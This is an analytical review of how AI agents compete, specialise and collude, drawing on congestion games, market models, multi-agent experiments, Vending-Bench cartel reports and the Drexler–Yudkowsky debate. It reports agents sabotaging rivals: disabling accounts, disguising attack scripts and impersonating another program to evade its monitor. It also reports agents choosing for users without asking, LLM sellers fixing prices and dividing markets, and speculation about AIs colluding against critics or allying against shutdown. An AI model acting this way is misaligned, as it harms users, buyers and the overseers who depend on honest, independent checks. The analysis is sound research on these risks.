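Dividing into two niches doubles each agent's payoff from 3 to 6, but each agent still has one rival. With four niches, each agent could have one to itself and earn 12. In general, if n agents spread evenly over R equal niches, each has n/R − 1 rivals. Separate roles therefore reduce competition but can't end it while agents outnumber niches.

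Each niche also has to be worth enough to attract an agent. If the second niche were worth only 2, all four agents would stay in the first, where each gets a quarter of 12, or 3. A designer could still assign one agent to the second niche, but that agent's share would fall from 3 to 2 while the others' rose to 4, giving it a reason to drift back to the first.

### Learners that specialise by competing

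Competition can create differences between agents that start out identical. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) tested this with learners that are simple prediction programs, not language models. Li ran the algorithm, NichePopulation, on data about cryptocurrency prices, commodity prices, weather, solar radiation, taxi traffic and air quality. Li divided each kind of data into regimes, which are recurring conditions such as a rising market or a rainy day. Taxi traffic has six regimes and the others have four. In each experiment, eight learners chose among five prediction methods for 500 rounds, and Li repeated each experiment 30 times.

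The algorithm works as follows.

1. All the learners start out identical. Each has the same uncertain beliefs about how well every method works in every regime. Each also has a niche affinity, a set of weights over the regimes that add up to 1. With four regimes, every weight starts at 0.25.
2. The program draws a regime for the round, such as a rising market.
3. Each learner draws a random score for each method from its beliefs about that regime, and uses the method with the highest score. Methods that have done well tend to get high scores, but a little-used method sometimes comes out on top.
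4. The learner with the best result wins. If there is a niche bonus, a learner's result counts for more when the regime is the one it has the most affinity for.
5. Only the winner learns. It becomes more confident in the method it used, and its affinity for that regime increases. In Li's worked example, one win in a rising market raises that weight from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowers the others to 0.22.

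Chance decides the early winners. A learner that happens to win in a rising market learns a little about which method works there, so it is more likely to win the next time the market rises. Over many rounds, it can become a lasting specialist in rising markets.

Li measures the result with a specialisation index,

SI = 1 − H / log R, where H = −Σ αᵣ log αᵣ.

Here αᵣ is a learner's weight on regime r, and H is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The index is 0 when the weights are equal and 1 when all the weight is on one regime. Weights of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 give about 0.52.

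| Data | Methods chosen at random | Competition, no bonus | Competition with bonus (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 0.132 | 0.314 | 0.786 |
| Commodities | 0.132 | 0.302 | 0.773 |
| Weather | 0.132 | 0.305 | 0.758 |
| Solar radiation | 0.132 | 0.256 | 0.764 |
| Taxi traffic | 0.103 | 0.294 | 0.573 |
| Air quality | 0.132 | 0.501 | 0.826 |
| Mean | 0.127 | 0.329 | 0.747 |

If there are four regimes and a learner spreads its remaining weight evenly, the three means correspond to putting about 53%, 70% and 92% of the weight on the favourite regime. Without the bonus, specialisation still rises above the random baseline, but only about a third as far, so the strong specialisation in the headline result depends on a reward for specialising. Li nevertheless concludes that competition causes specialisation and that the bonus only speeds it up.

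Without a bonus, a learner's affinity only records where it has won and has no effect on which method it uses or whether it wins. An index of 0.33 therefore means that wins cluster more than luck alone would produce. Because the index describes each learner separately, eight learners that all favoured the same regime could each score close to 1, as Li acknowledges when discussing environments with a single regime. A high average therefore doesn't establish that the learners divided the regimes between them, though the populations did use 87% of the available methods, which is some evidence of variety.

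Li also did not run the comparison that would best isolate the effect of competition, which would use a population where every learner, not just the winner, updates its beliefs after every round. Li lists this as a limitation. Li did run a comparison with three standard methods for training several agents, which averaged about 0.17 on four of the data sets, but did not tune them. Two of the three, QMIX and independent Q-learning, have identical scores to three decimal places on all four sets. Different algorithms are very unlikely to match that closely by chance, so something may have gone wrong in the comparison.

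The specialised populations predicted 26.5% better, on average, than populations in which every learner always used the single best method. This gain may not come from dividing up the work, because each learner in NichePopulation keeps separate beliefs about each regime, and a single learner could in principle switch methods as conditions changed. Li did not compare the population with a single program that always picked the right method for the regime.

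The experiment does not show whether specialising reduces rivalry. All eight learners take part in every round and exactly one wins, so they win one round in eight on average, however specialised they become. Each may win more often in its own regime and less often elsewhere. But a learner cannot leave a crowded regime and earn something in an empty one, whereas an agent in a congestion game can.

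### The flaw in the proof

Li also offers a proof that identical learners can't coexist. According to Proposition 1, if there are more learners than regimes and two learners have the same affinities, they are not in a Nash equilibrium, so at least one of them could earn more by changing. The payoff in the proof is V/k, as in the congestion game, minus a cost of competing.

Li gives the wrong payoff for a learner that moves to a new regime. The printed formula is V/(k − 1), where k is the number of learners associated with the new regime. But the move adds a learner to that regime, so the payoff should be V/(k + 1). In the two-and-two arrangement, a learner earns 6 by staying. Under the printed formula it would earn 12/(2 − 1), or 12, by moving, but under the corrected formula it would earn only 12/3, or 4, so it stays.

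Four learners in two equal regimes are therefore a counterexample, at least if competition lowers payoffs by the same amount in both. There are more learners than regimes, each learner has the same affinities as another, and none gains by switching regimes. If competition lowered payoffs more in crowded regimes, switching would be even less attractive.

The same problem arises whenever there are more learners than regimes and each learner specialises in one regime. At least two learners must then share a speciality, so the proposition would rule out every arrangement of specialists. But Rosenthal proved that a stable arrangement always exists in this kind of game. Li's own experiments had eight learners and at most six regimes, so some sharing was unavoidable.

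Competition spreads agents across niches, but it doesn't give each agent a niche of its own. If all the agents crowd into one niche while an equally valuable one is empty, an agent gains by moving to the empty one. When all niches are equally valuable, no agent gains by moving once the numbers in any two niches differ by no more than one.

The simulations didn't use the proposition, so the error doesn't invalidate them. They support the narrower conclusion that winner-take-all learning can turn small random differences into lasting specialities, and that this effect is stronger when the rules also reward specialising.

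### When less rivalry costs the customer

The congestion game treats the value of a niche as fixed. In a market, the value depends partly on how hard the sellers compete, because rivals who offer the same thing push the price down.

In *Stability in Competition* (1929), the economist Harold Hotelling imagined two sellers on a street, with buyers spread evenly along it. Buyers pay the price plus the cost of travelling to the seller. Position on the street can also stand for a product feature. One end might be a fast code review and the other a thorough one, with each buyer wanting a particular balance. Hotelling concluded that the sellers would both move towards the middle.

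Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse found a mistake in Hotelling's argument in 1979. When the sellers are close together but not in the same place, no pair of prices is stable, because a seller can win its rival's whole market by undercutting slightly. The three economists changed the model so that travel costs rise with the square of the distance, which makes the sellers move to opposite ends of the street.

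The reason is visible in the price. Let the street have length 1, let the sellers stand D apart at equal distances from its middle, and let each unit cost c to supply. A buyer who travels a distance d pays td², where t measures how much buyers mind a poor fit. Every buyer buys one unit. If one seller charges a unit more than the other, it loses a share 1/(2tD) of all buyers. Starting with half the buyers, it stops raising its price p when the extra revenue equals the margin lost on departing buyers:

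1/2 = (p − c) / (2tD), which gives p = c + tD.

The margin is proportional to the distance between the sellers. The results below use c = 2 and t = 4.

| Distance between sellers | Price | Average cost of poor fit | Average total cost to a buyer | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both in the middle) | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 4.08 | 1 |
| 1 (opposite ends) | 6.00 | 0.33 | 6.33 | 2 |

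When the two sellers move from the middle of the street to opposite ends, the price triples but buyers get no better fit on average. The fit is best when the sellers are half a street apart, but buyers are still worse off than with two identical sellers, because the higher price costs them far more than the better fit saves.

The sellers in this example do not collude. Each seller's price is the best response to the other's in a single round, so the non-collusive benchmark rises as the sellers become less alike. A regulator who looked only at the price, or compared it with a benchmark for identical sellers, might suspect an agreement to divide the market where there was none.

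The model applies to substitutes, products that a buyer chooses between. A coding agent and a testing agent are complements, because a customer who wants working software needs both. Giving them separate jobs therefore doesn't remove an alternative. Customers might lose an alternative if two competing coding services were given different specialities, although some would gain from a service that suited them better.

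### Job titles and separate files

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, which used groups of 10 to 80 agents, prescribed teams and an appointed CEO made little difference. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the shared project, and the decline was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most of them unresolved.

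Anthropic also measured how much agents worked on the same code. A score of 0 means nobody else wrote any part of an agent's files, while a score near 1 means the agent mostly made small additions to files others had written. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because they kept to their own files. They had separated into niches by file rather than by job title.

Anthropic says the prompts made little difference but gives no separate figures for each one, which weakens the evidence against job titles. The published scores for merging and sharing are averages over all three prompts, so they can't show whether prescribed roles reduced conflicts for some models or group sizes.

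*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an unsigned commentary, suggests why the CEO achieved so little. The appointment was only text in a prompt. The CEO could not cancel work or control a budget, and it had no master task list that the others could not change. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not test a CEO with those powers.

### Different instructions on one server

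Different instructions can also create a conflict. Anthropic put three copies of the same model on separate virtual computers and told each to translate the same Python program, on a shared fourth computer, into a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The agents did not know about each other at the start. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

Agents on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped a rival's programs. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its attack script a harmless-looking name to make it harder to find and stop.

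Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up. A truce required every agent to agree to a resolution. The fourth group contained the runs that never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled | Dozens still unresolved after four hours |
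| Opus 4.8 | Most settled | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled; in some, a lockout came first and a truce followed | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, some after a lockout | Mostly within two hours |

A truce between agents can be bad for their users. In many cases the agents apologised, removed their attack code and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one run, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but that it expected to win. The other two agents then gave up their assignments. At most one user could have got the requested language anyway, but the choice belonged to the users, and the agents made it without asking them.

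Anthropic deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and wide control over the shared computer. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the 98% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how such conflicts end in ordinary use. Anthropic also didn't include a version with compatible assignments, such as one agent rewriting the program, another testing it and a third writing its manual. That comparison would show how much of the fighting came from incompatible goals and how much from finding unfamiliar agents on the same machine.

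The result still shows that different instructions don't always reduce competition. The three agents had different assignments, but all of them applied to one program that could end up in only one language. In the congestion game, agents in a crowded niche each get a share, but here one agent's success made the others' impossible, and there was no second niche to move to. If all three had been assigned Rust, they would have duplicated work, but each could have accepted another's finished version.

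### Shared resources and compatible goals

Whether two agents compete depends more on what they share and whether both can succeed than on how different their instructions are. Two reviewers with identical prompts can read the same code without competing if each earns credit for its own report. A coder and a database specialist with different prompts will compete if both need the only test server for the same hour.

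Groups of agents that serve different people face both problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose agents had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some groups stalled as they grew.

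The remedies depended on what had gone wrong. Where agents shared a budget, Paliskara and colleagues improved results by designating a team leader and stating priorities clearly. Unlike a title such as "art director," the leader's role directly affects who gets the scarce resource. For food orders, barring agents from ordering until they had read their messages worked better than trying again.

Deciding who can change which files may help the software team more than writing more distinctive job descriptions. Separate copies of the code would have kept the three migrating agents from sabotaging each other's work in progress. But each would have finished with a version in a different language, and someone would still have had to choose which one to deploy.

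## When dividing the work is itself collusion

Agents that keep to separate niches compete less, and rival sellers can arrange this on purpose by dividing a market by territory, product or customer. For example, two code-review services might agree that one will serve only banks and the other only hospitals. Each then has customers who can't switch to the other, so it can charge more or do less work.

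An outsider would see the same thing if one service knew banking software better and the other knew hospital software better. Either way, each service has all the customers in its field. The difference is whether each would take the other's customers if doing so were profitable, which market shares don't show.

### A market with two goods

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, set up a market in which specialising both saves money and can hurt buyers. Two firms can each make two goods, A and B, and every round they decide how many units of each to produce. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms don't set prices. Instead, the price of each good depends on Q, the total number of units the two firms make:

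price = 100 − Q/2.

In the main version, firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while firm 2 can make A for 50 and B for 40.

In the non-collusive benchmark, each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units of good A, firm 1 earns (100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁, which is highest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. Firm 2 has the higher cost and does best with q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold when firm 1 makes 46.7 units and firm 2 makes 26.7. Firm 1 then earns 1,089 from A and firm 2 earns 356. The positions are reversed in B, so each firm earns 1,444 a round across both goods.

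If each firm instead makes only its cheaper good, it does best with 60 units, which sell at 70 each and earn it 1,800.

| For each good, per round | Benchmark | One firm per good |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,344 | 900 |
| Profit of both firms | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Total surplus | 2,789 | 2,700 |

Buyers lose 444 on each good when the firms specialise, but total surplus falls by only 89 because production also becomes cheaper. At the benchmark, each good's higher-cost firm makes 26.7 units of it at an extra cost of 10 per unit. Specialising saves this extra cost, 267 per good, but the cut in output reduces surplus by 356. The decision to specialise is therefore both an efficient division of labour and collusion.

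The firms could save on production without hurting buyers. If each made all 73.3 units of the good it makes more cheaply, the price would stay at 63.3 and each firm would earn 1,711. Cutting output to 60 raises each firm's profit to 1,800. Three-quarters of a firm's gain from dividing the market comes from cheaper production. The remaining 89 comes from the higher price, which costs buyers 444.

Each firm also has a reason to break the arrangement. While firm 2 makes 60 units of B, firm 1 can add 20 units of its own. This lowers the price of B from 70 to 60 and earns firm 1 an extra 200 for one round. If both firms then return to the benchmark, the patience threshold is (2,000 − 1,800) / (2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36, so even fairly impatient firms could keep the market divided.

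### Earlier experiments with one product

Experiments on collusion between algorithms began with sellers who set the price of a single product. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action earns in each situation. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs learned to charge well above the competitive benchmark without exchanging messages. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This suggests that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

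Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported a similar result for language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 rounds. The agents had no training in the task and carried written notes from one round to the next.

### What the language models did with two goods

Lin and colleagues also let their agents keep notes, in one file for plans and another for insights. Both firms in a run used the same model and couldn't send each other messages. Each agent saw the results of up to 15 previous rounds, including prices and its own quantities, market shares and profits, but not its rival's profits.

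Every run lasted 50 rounds, but the agents didn't know this. In theory, agents who know which round is last won't cooperate at all. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone will cheat then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

The prompt set the highest possible long-run profit as the goal and contained nothing about collusion. It did include the point that making little or none of a product could make sense if this earned more, especially when costs were high, so the agents didn't have to come up with the idea of leaving a market on their own.

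Lin and colleagues measured the outcome in two ways.

- The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, it is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. At the benchmark in this market it is 0.54.
- The consumer surplus ratio divides consumer surplus by its value at the benchmark. It is 1 at the benchmark and 0.67 if each firm sells only its cheaper good at the monopoly price.

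In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the index was 1.0 for both goods, meaning the firms had divided the market completely. The ratio was about 0.73, so buyers had lost about 27% of their surplus, close to the 33% they would lose under full collusion.

Lin and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They report that many divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers, which is the harm that makes dividing a market collusion.

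GPT-4.1 still divided the market at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. There were five runs with unequal costs and five with equal costs at each temperature.

In another variation, the costs were almost the same, at 49 and 50, and GPT-4.1 again divided the market. Efficiency hardly justifies the division here, because by the same calculation as before, specialising saves only 33 per good, and total surplus falls by 317 instead of 89.

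The experiment gives only limited evidence about why the agents stayed apart. Lin and colleagues argue that the agents never returned to a market they had left because they understood that the rival would retaliate. But their appendix includes notes in which a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considers returning to a market it had left. A GPT-4.1 agent's notes recommend leaving B when total supply keeps B's price below cost, which is sensible whether or not anyone is colluding. Lin and colleagues also couldn't observe a punishment, because they didn't force a firm to enter its rival's market the way Calvano and colleagues had forced a price cut.

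Their main statistical test compares the rounds within a run with the benchmark. It can show that a particular run differed from competition, but not how often a new run would. They also used only two firms, and *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) notes that earlier research found less collusion as the number of firms grew.

### A divided market can be good for buyers

The first version of the experiment used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in that version often produced more than a monopolist would and settled on a split of about 80 units to 5.

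Suppose each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other. The HHI is then 0.89, so the market looks almost completely divided. But total output of each good is 85 units, more than the 73.3 at the benchmark, and the price is only 57.5. This isn't collusion, because consumer surplus is 1,806 per good, 34% above the benchmark, and each firm earns 1,438, slightly less than at the benchmark.

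Complete specialisation can also result from competition. If the two firms set prices rather than quantities, firm 1 could sell A at just under 50, a price at which firm 2 can't make a profit, and firm 2 could do the same with B. Each good would then have a single seller and an HHI of 1, but the price would be about 50 and consumer surplus about 2,500. The same market shares can therefore occur with a price of about 50 under competition or 70 under collusion.

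### Telling specialisation from collusion

A better test is whether each firm does what would earn it the most in a single round. In the two-good market, this test involves three checks.

| What to check | Specialisation without collusion | Market division |
|---|---|---|
| Output and price | At least 73.3 units of each good, at 63.3 or less | Fewer units at a higher price |
| Entry when it would pay | A firm starts to sell the other good | It stays out, although 20 units would earn it 200 |
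| Response to a rival's exit | A firm whose rival leaves A goes on selling B | It leaves B in return |

The entry check requires knowing what it would cost a firm to make the other good. At a price of 70, a firm that can make it for 50 has a reason to enter, but one whose cost is 70 would stay out even without collusion. An experimenter can also force a firm to enter and then watch whether the rival retaliates in the good the entrant already made. Retaliation there is strong evidence of collusion, because the entry didn't change what is most profitable in that good.

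The exit check relies on the two goods having separate demand. If firm 2 leaves A, firm 1 should expand its output of A from 46.7 to 60 units, but its best output of B is still 26.7 units, which earn 356 a round. Giving up that profit makes sense only if firm 1 expects something in return. Firms with limited capacity are an exception. In Lin's market a firm can make 100 units in total, enough for both goods, but one that could make only 60 would have an innocent reason to move all its production to A.

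The same checks can help when two agents review code and each takes half of the folders. If they find at least as many bugs as they did before the split, they have probably just divided up the work. If one notices a bug in the other's folders and keeps quiet so that the other will keep quiet in return, they are colluding, and the user gets worse software.

### Meeting in several markets

Firms in the two-good market can divide it only because they compete in both goods. If A were the only good, firm 2 would earn 356 a round by competing and nothing by staying out, so it wouldn't leave however patient it was. It leaves A because firm 1 leaves B in exchange, which raises firm 2's profit in B from 1,089 to 1,800.

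Economists call this multimarket contact. B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) that it doesn't always make collusion easier. It adds nothing when the firms are identical, the markets are identical and the cost of a unit doesn't depend on how many a firm makes. Firms that meet in more markets have more to lose from a price war, but a firm that expects punishment in every market will cheat in all of them at once, so its gain from cheating grows as fast as its loss.

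In the earlier example of two sellers choosing whole-number prices, the threshold was (180 − 120) / (180 − 30), or 0.4. If the same sellers meet in two such markets, all the amounts double, and the threshold is (360 − 240) / (360 − 60), which is still 0.4.

Contact across markets can help sellers collude when the markets differ. Suppose that in the second market colluding earns 110, cheating earns 180 and competing earns 80, so the threshold is 0.7. Sellers who give the next round a weight of 0.6 can collude in the first market but not in the second. If they respond to cheating in either market by ending collusion in both, combining the gains and losses gives a joint threshold of (60 + 70) / (150 + 100), or 0.52. They can now collude in both, because the threat of losing collusion in the first market is more than enough to deter cheating there, and the excess helps deter cheating in the second.

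Differences between firms can also make contact useful. Bernheim and Whinston showed that firms with different costs may develop spheres of influence, in which each firm holds back in the market where its rival is more efficient. Lin's market is an example.

This suggests one way distinct roles might prevent collusion. A firm could put a separate agent in charge of each good and reward it only for the profit on that good. Firm 2's agent for A would then lose 356 a round by staying out and gain nothing from the higher profit on B, so it would no longer profit from dividing the market. The two firms' agents for A could still collude by cutting their output, though. Lin and colleagues gave each firm a single agent for both goods, so their results don't show whether splitting the job would work.

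### A repeat with newer models

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with three models from 2025: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the HHI exceeded the benchmark. Ninety runs had no rules against collusion, and some of these used two different models. Of the 90, 50% were rated severe and another 21% strong, the next level down.

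Prohibiting collusion and market division in the prompt made little difference, and 44% of runs still showed severe collusion. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the average rating even rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

But the rating does not depend on price or consumer surplus. Two firms that each made 80 units of one good and 5 of the other would get the highest rating, even though their buyers would be better off than at the benchmark.

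The published profits also suggest that the agents may not have gained from dividing the market. Without any rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run. At the benchmark, they would together earn 2,889 per round. Lin's runs lasted 50 rounds, and the agents in the repeat saw a rolling record of 30 rounds. The average profit would be 55% of the benchmark over 50 rounds and 92% over 30.

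Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.63 for these runs, but this mostly reflects the number of rounds. Dividing the profit of a whole run by the benchmark profit of a single round and subtracting 1 gives exactly that figure. The experiment is good evidence that newer models also divide up the goods, but it doesn't establish that they raised prices by doing so.

### Price floors and an offer to share out niches

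Anthropic's research on groups of agents also included a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches." The sellers had identical costs, so dividing the niches would not have saved money on supplies, and the agent's stated reason was to avoid a price war. In another setting, the same offer might be a sensible way to divide up work. Anthropic reports the offer but doesn't say that the sellers went on to divide the market.

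Without a private channel, the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices aren't enough to show it. Sellers of identical products who compete as hard as they can will also end up with matching prices, close to the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic doesn't give the prices the sellers settled on, the number of runs or the model.

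The early agreements are still notable because a collusive price is harder to sustain with more sellers. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for the larger groups or say how long the price floors lasted, so it isn't clear whether the agents kept to the prices they agreed on.

### Cartels between vending machines

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, has a competitive version called the Arena. According to Futurism, each agent runs its own machine at a shared location. The agents can also message and trade with each other. Several of Anthropic's models have formed cartels in the Arena, and Anthropic's changes to their training offer some evidence about why.

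Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that Anthropic found this training had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and left it out of the new model. It also reports that Andon Labs found no clear cases of the concerning behaviour earlier models had shown. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviours, in which he includes illegal cartels, disappeared.

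Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception seen in earlier models was gone, but that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided markets with its rivals, though less often than those models had. In one run, the agent considered whether someone might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices.

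Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. In the single-player version, which starts with $500, it finished with $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the missing training. Andon Labs suspects memory also played a part, because at the highest effort setting Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to condense its history more than twice as often. At a lower setting it finished with $5,787, closer to Opus 4.7's $7,971.

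The two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and Andon Labs thinks it turned down schemes mainly to avoid being punished. It might therefore collude more or less often in a real business.

Later models continued to form cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion in an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

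In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later proposed that the sellers set minimum prices or split the products between them. Splitting products can be easier to mistake for ordinary specialisation than setting minimum prices.

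The agents often broke their agreements. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Undercutting is very tempting because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three machines charge the same price and share the customers equally, one that slightly undercuts the others can almost triple its sales until they respond.

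## Whether differences between agents make collusion harder

In the last of those vending-machine tests, the sellers that kept breaking their agreements ran on models from three companies. The test doesn't show whether agents that differ enough are unable to keep a cartel going, because the same customers would have tempted identical sellers to cheat too.

### Conditions that help or disrupt collusion

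The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can readily prevent AI systems from colluding. He was defending a plan for getting reliable answers from systems far more capable than people. Several systems would propose answers and others would criticise them, so nobody would have to trust any single system. The usual objection is that the systems would collude to deceive people.

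Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions a designer controls. He listed five, and in 2022 he added a sixth, about communication. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) keeps all six.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design choice that disrupts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few agents | Many agents | Several systems propose competing answers |
| Defectors | Collusion survives them | One is enough to ruin it | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
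| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any agent can reach any other | Few channels | Components connect only where the task needs it |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Fixed models answer each question without memory |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Agents lack key facts | Each system gets only the information for its task |

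Drexler thinks engineers have ordinary reasons to make the choices in the last column, such as better answers and fewer unwanted dependencies. Suppose five systems each propose a fix for a software fault, and ten critics examine the proposals. Each critic sees a proposal and the specification, remembers no earlier cases and can't message the proposers. A proposer that hides a flaw needs all ten critics to stay silent about it, but it can't ask them to or reward them later.

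Many recent agent teams differ from the systems Drexler describes. Avalon-M1's specialists share a model and a message board, and Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents shared a prompt and a forum. These choices have practical reasons, since agents that work on one project for hours need to know what the others have done. Drexler's conditions may be easy to meet in a system that answers separate questions, but designers of long-running teams would often have to give something up to meet them.

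He also claims only that some arrangements of highly capable systems resist collusion, against the view that all such systems would inevitably collude. One failed design therefore doesn't refute him, but his argument doesn't guarantee that any particular design will work.

### Would capable agents find a way to cooperate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, disagreed with Drexler in a 2022 reply. He considered twenty agents, all much smarter than people, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed each other. Yudkowsky thought it arrogant to expect that people could make them choose betrayal. He argued that each agent could model how the others reason and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return, but that people couldn't join the agreement because they couldn't model the agents well enough.

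Drexler answered that this was no argument against his proposal. He was describing systems that do bounded tasks, and he doubted that a system that is very good at a task must have a mind with its own plans. He also thought that anyone who dismisses a promising approach to safety should offer something close to a theorem. In 2019 he had argued that systems clever enough to infer each other's existence would also infer that some of the others were judges and competitors, which would make joint deception risky.

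Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way. He accepted that designers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he doubted that weak systems could protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler thought weak systems could help a great deal, for example by designing defences and testing them against simulated attacks. Yudkowsky also saw a danger in the checking roles, because an AI that has to catch others in deception must learn to reason about minds and deception. He would rather build one that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem.

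Other participants argued about whether agents with unrelated goals have anything to offer each other. One said two agents that each want to remake the universe in their own way are in total conflict, since only one can succeed. Another pointed out that both lose if people shut them down first.

Suppose two agents each value controlling the future at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they join forces and then have equal chances of winning control, each expects 0.5. If people shut both down, each gets 0, so both gain from the alliance. The gain disappears only if their goals are exactly opposed. An agent that values its rival's victory at −1 expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 from the alliance, the same as from being shut down.

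Agents with unrelated goals can therefore gain from a deal with each other, but either could also gain from a deal with people. If people could credibly offer one agent something it valued at 0.6 for exposing the other, that agent would do better to accept.

Yudkowsky's conclusion requires agents that care about what happens beyond their current task, prefer some joint outcome to honest work, and understand each other well enough to rely on a promise that nobody enforces. Drexler's conclusion depends on designers controlling what each system knows and which other systems it can contact. It also requires critics that don't all fail for the same reason, and people who recognise a valid warning even when only one critic gives it.

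### Ten critics and a common cause

Drexler's case for using many critics depends heavily on the critics being independent. Suppose each critic stays silent about a bad answer with probability 0.9, whether because it missed the fault or because it is colluding. If ten critics decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If they always act alike, that probability is 0.9, the same as for a single critic.

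Real critics probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated. Suppose that in half of all cases a common cause, such as a blind spot in a shared model, makes all ten act the same way, and that in the other half they decide independently. The probability that all ten stay silent is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.62.

| Critics | Independent | Common cause in half of cases | Always alike |
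|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Fifty independent critics are almost certain to expose the bad answer. But if a common cause determines whether the critics stay silent in half of cases, the probability that they all stay silent is at least 0.45, however many there are. Making the critics less alike would then help more than adding more of them.

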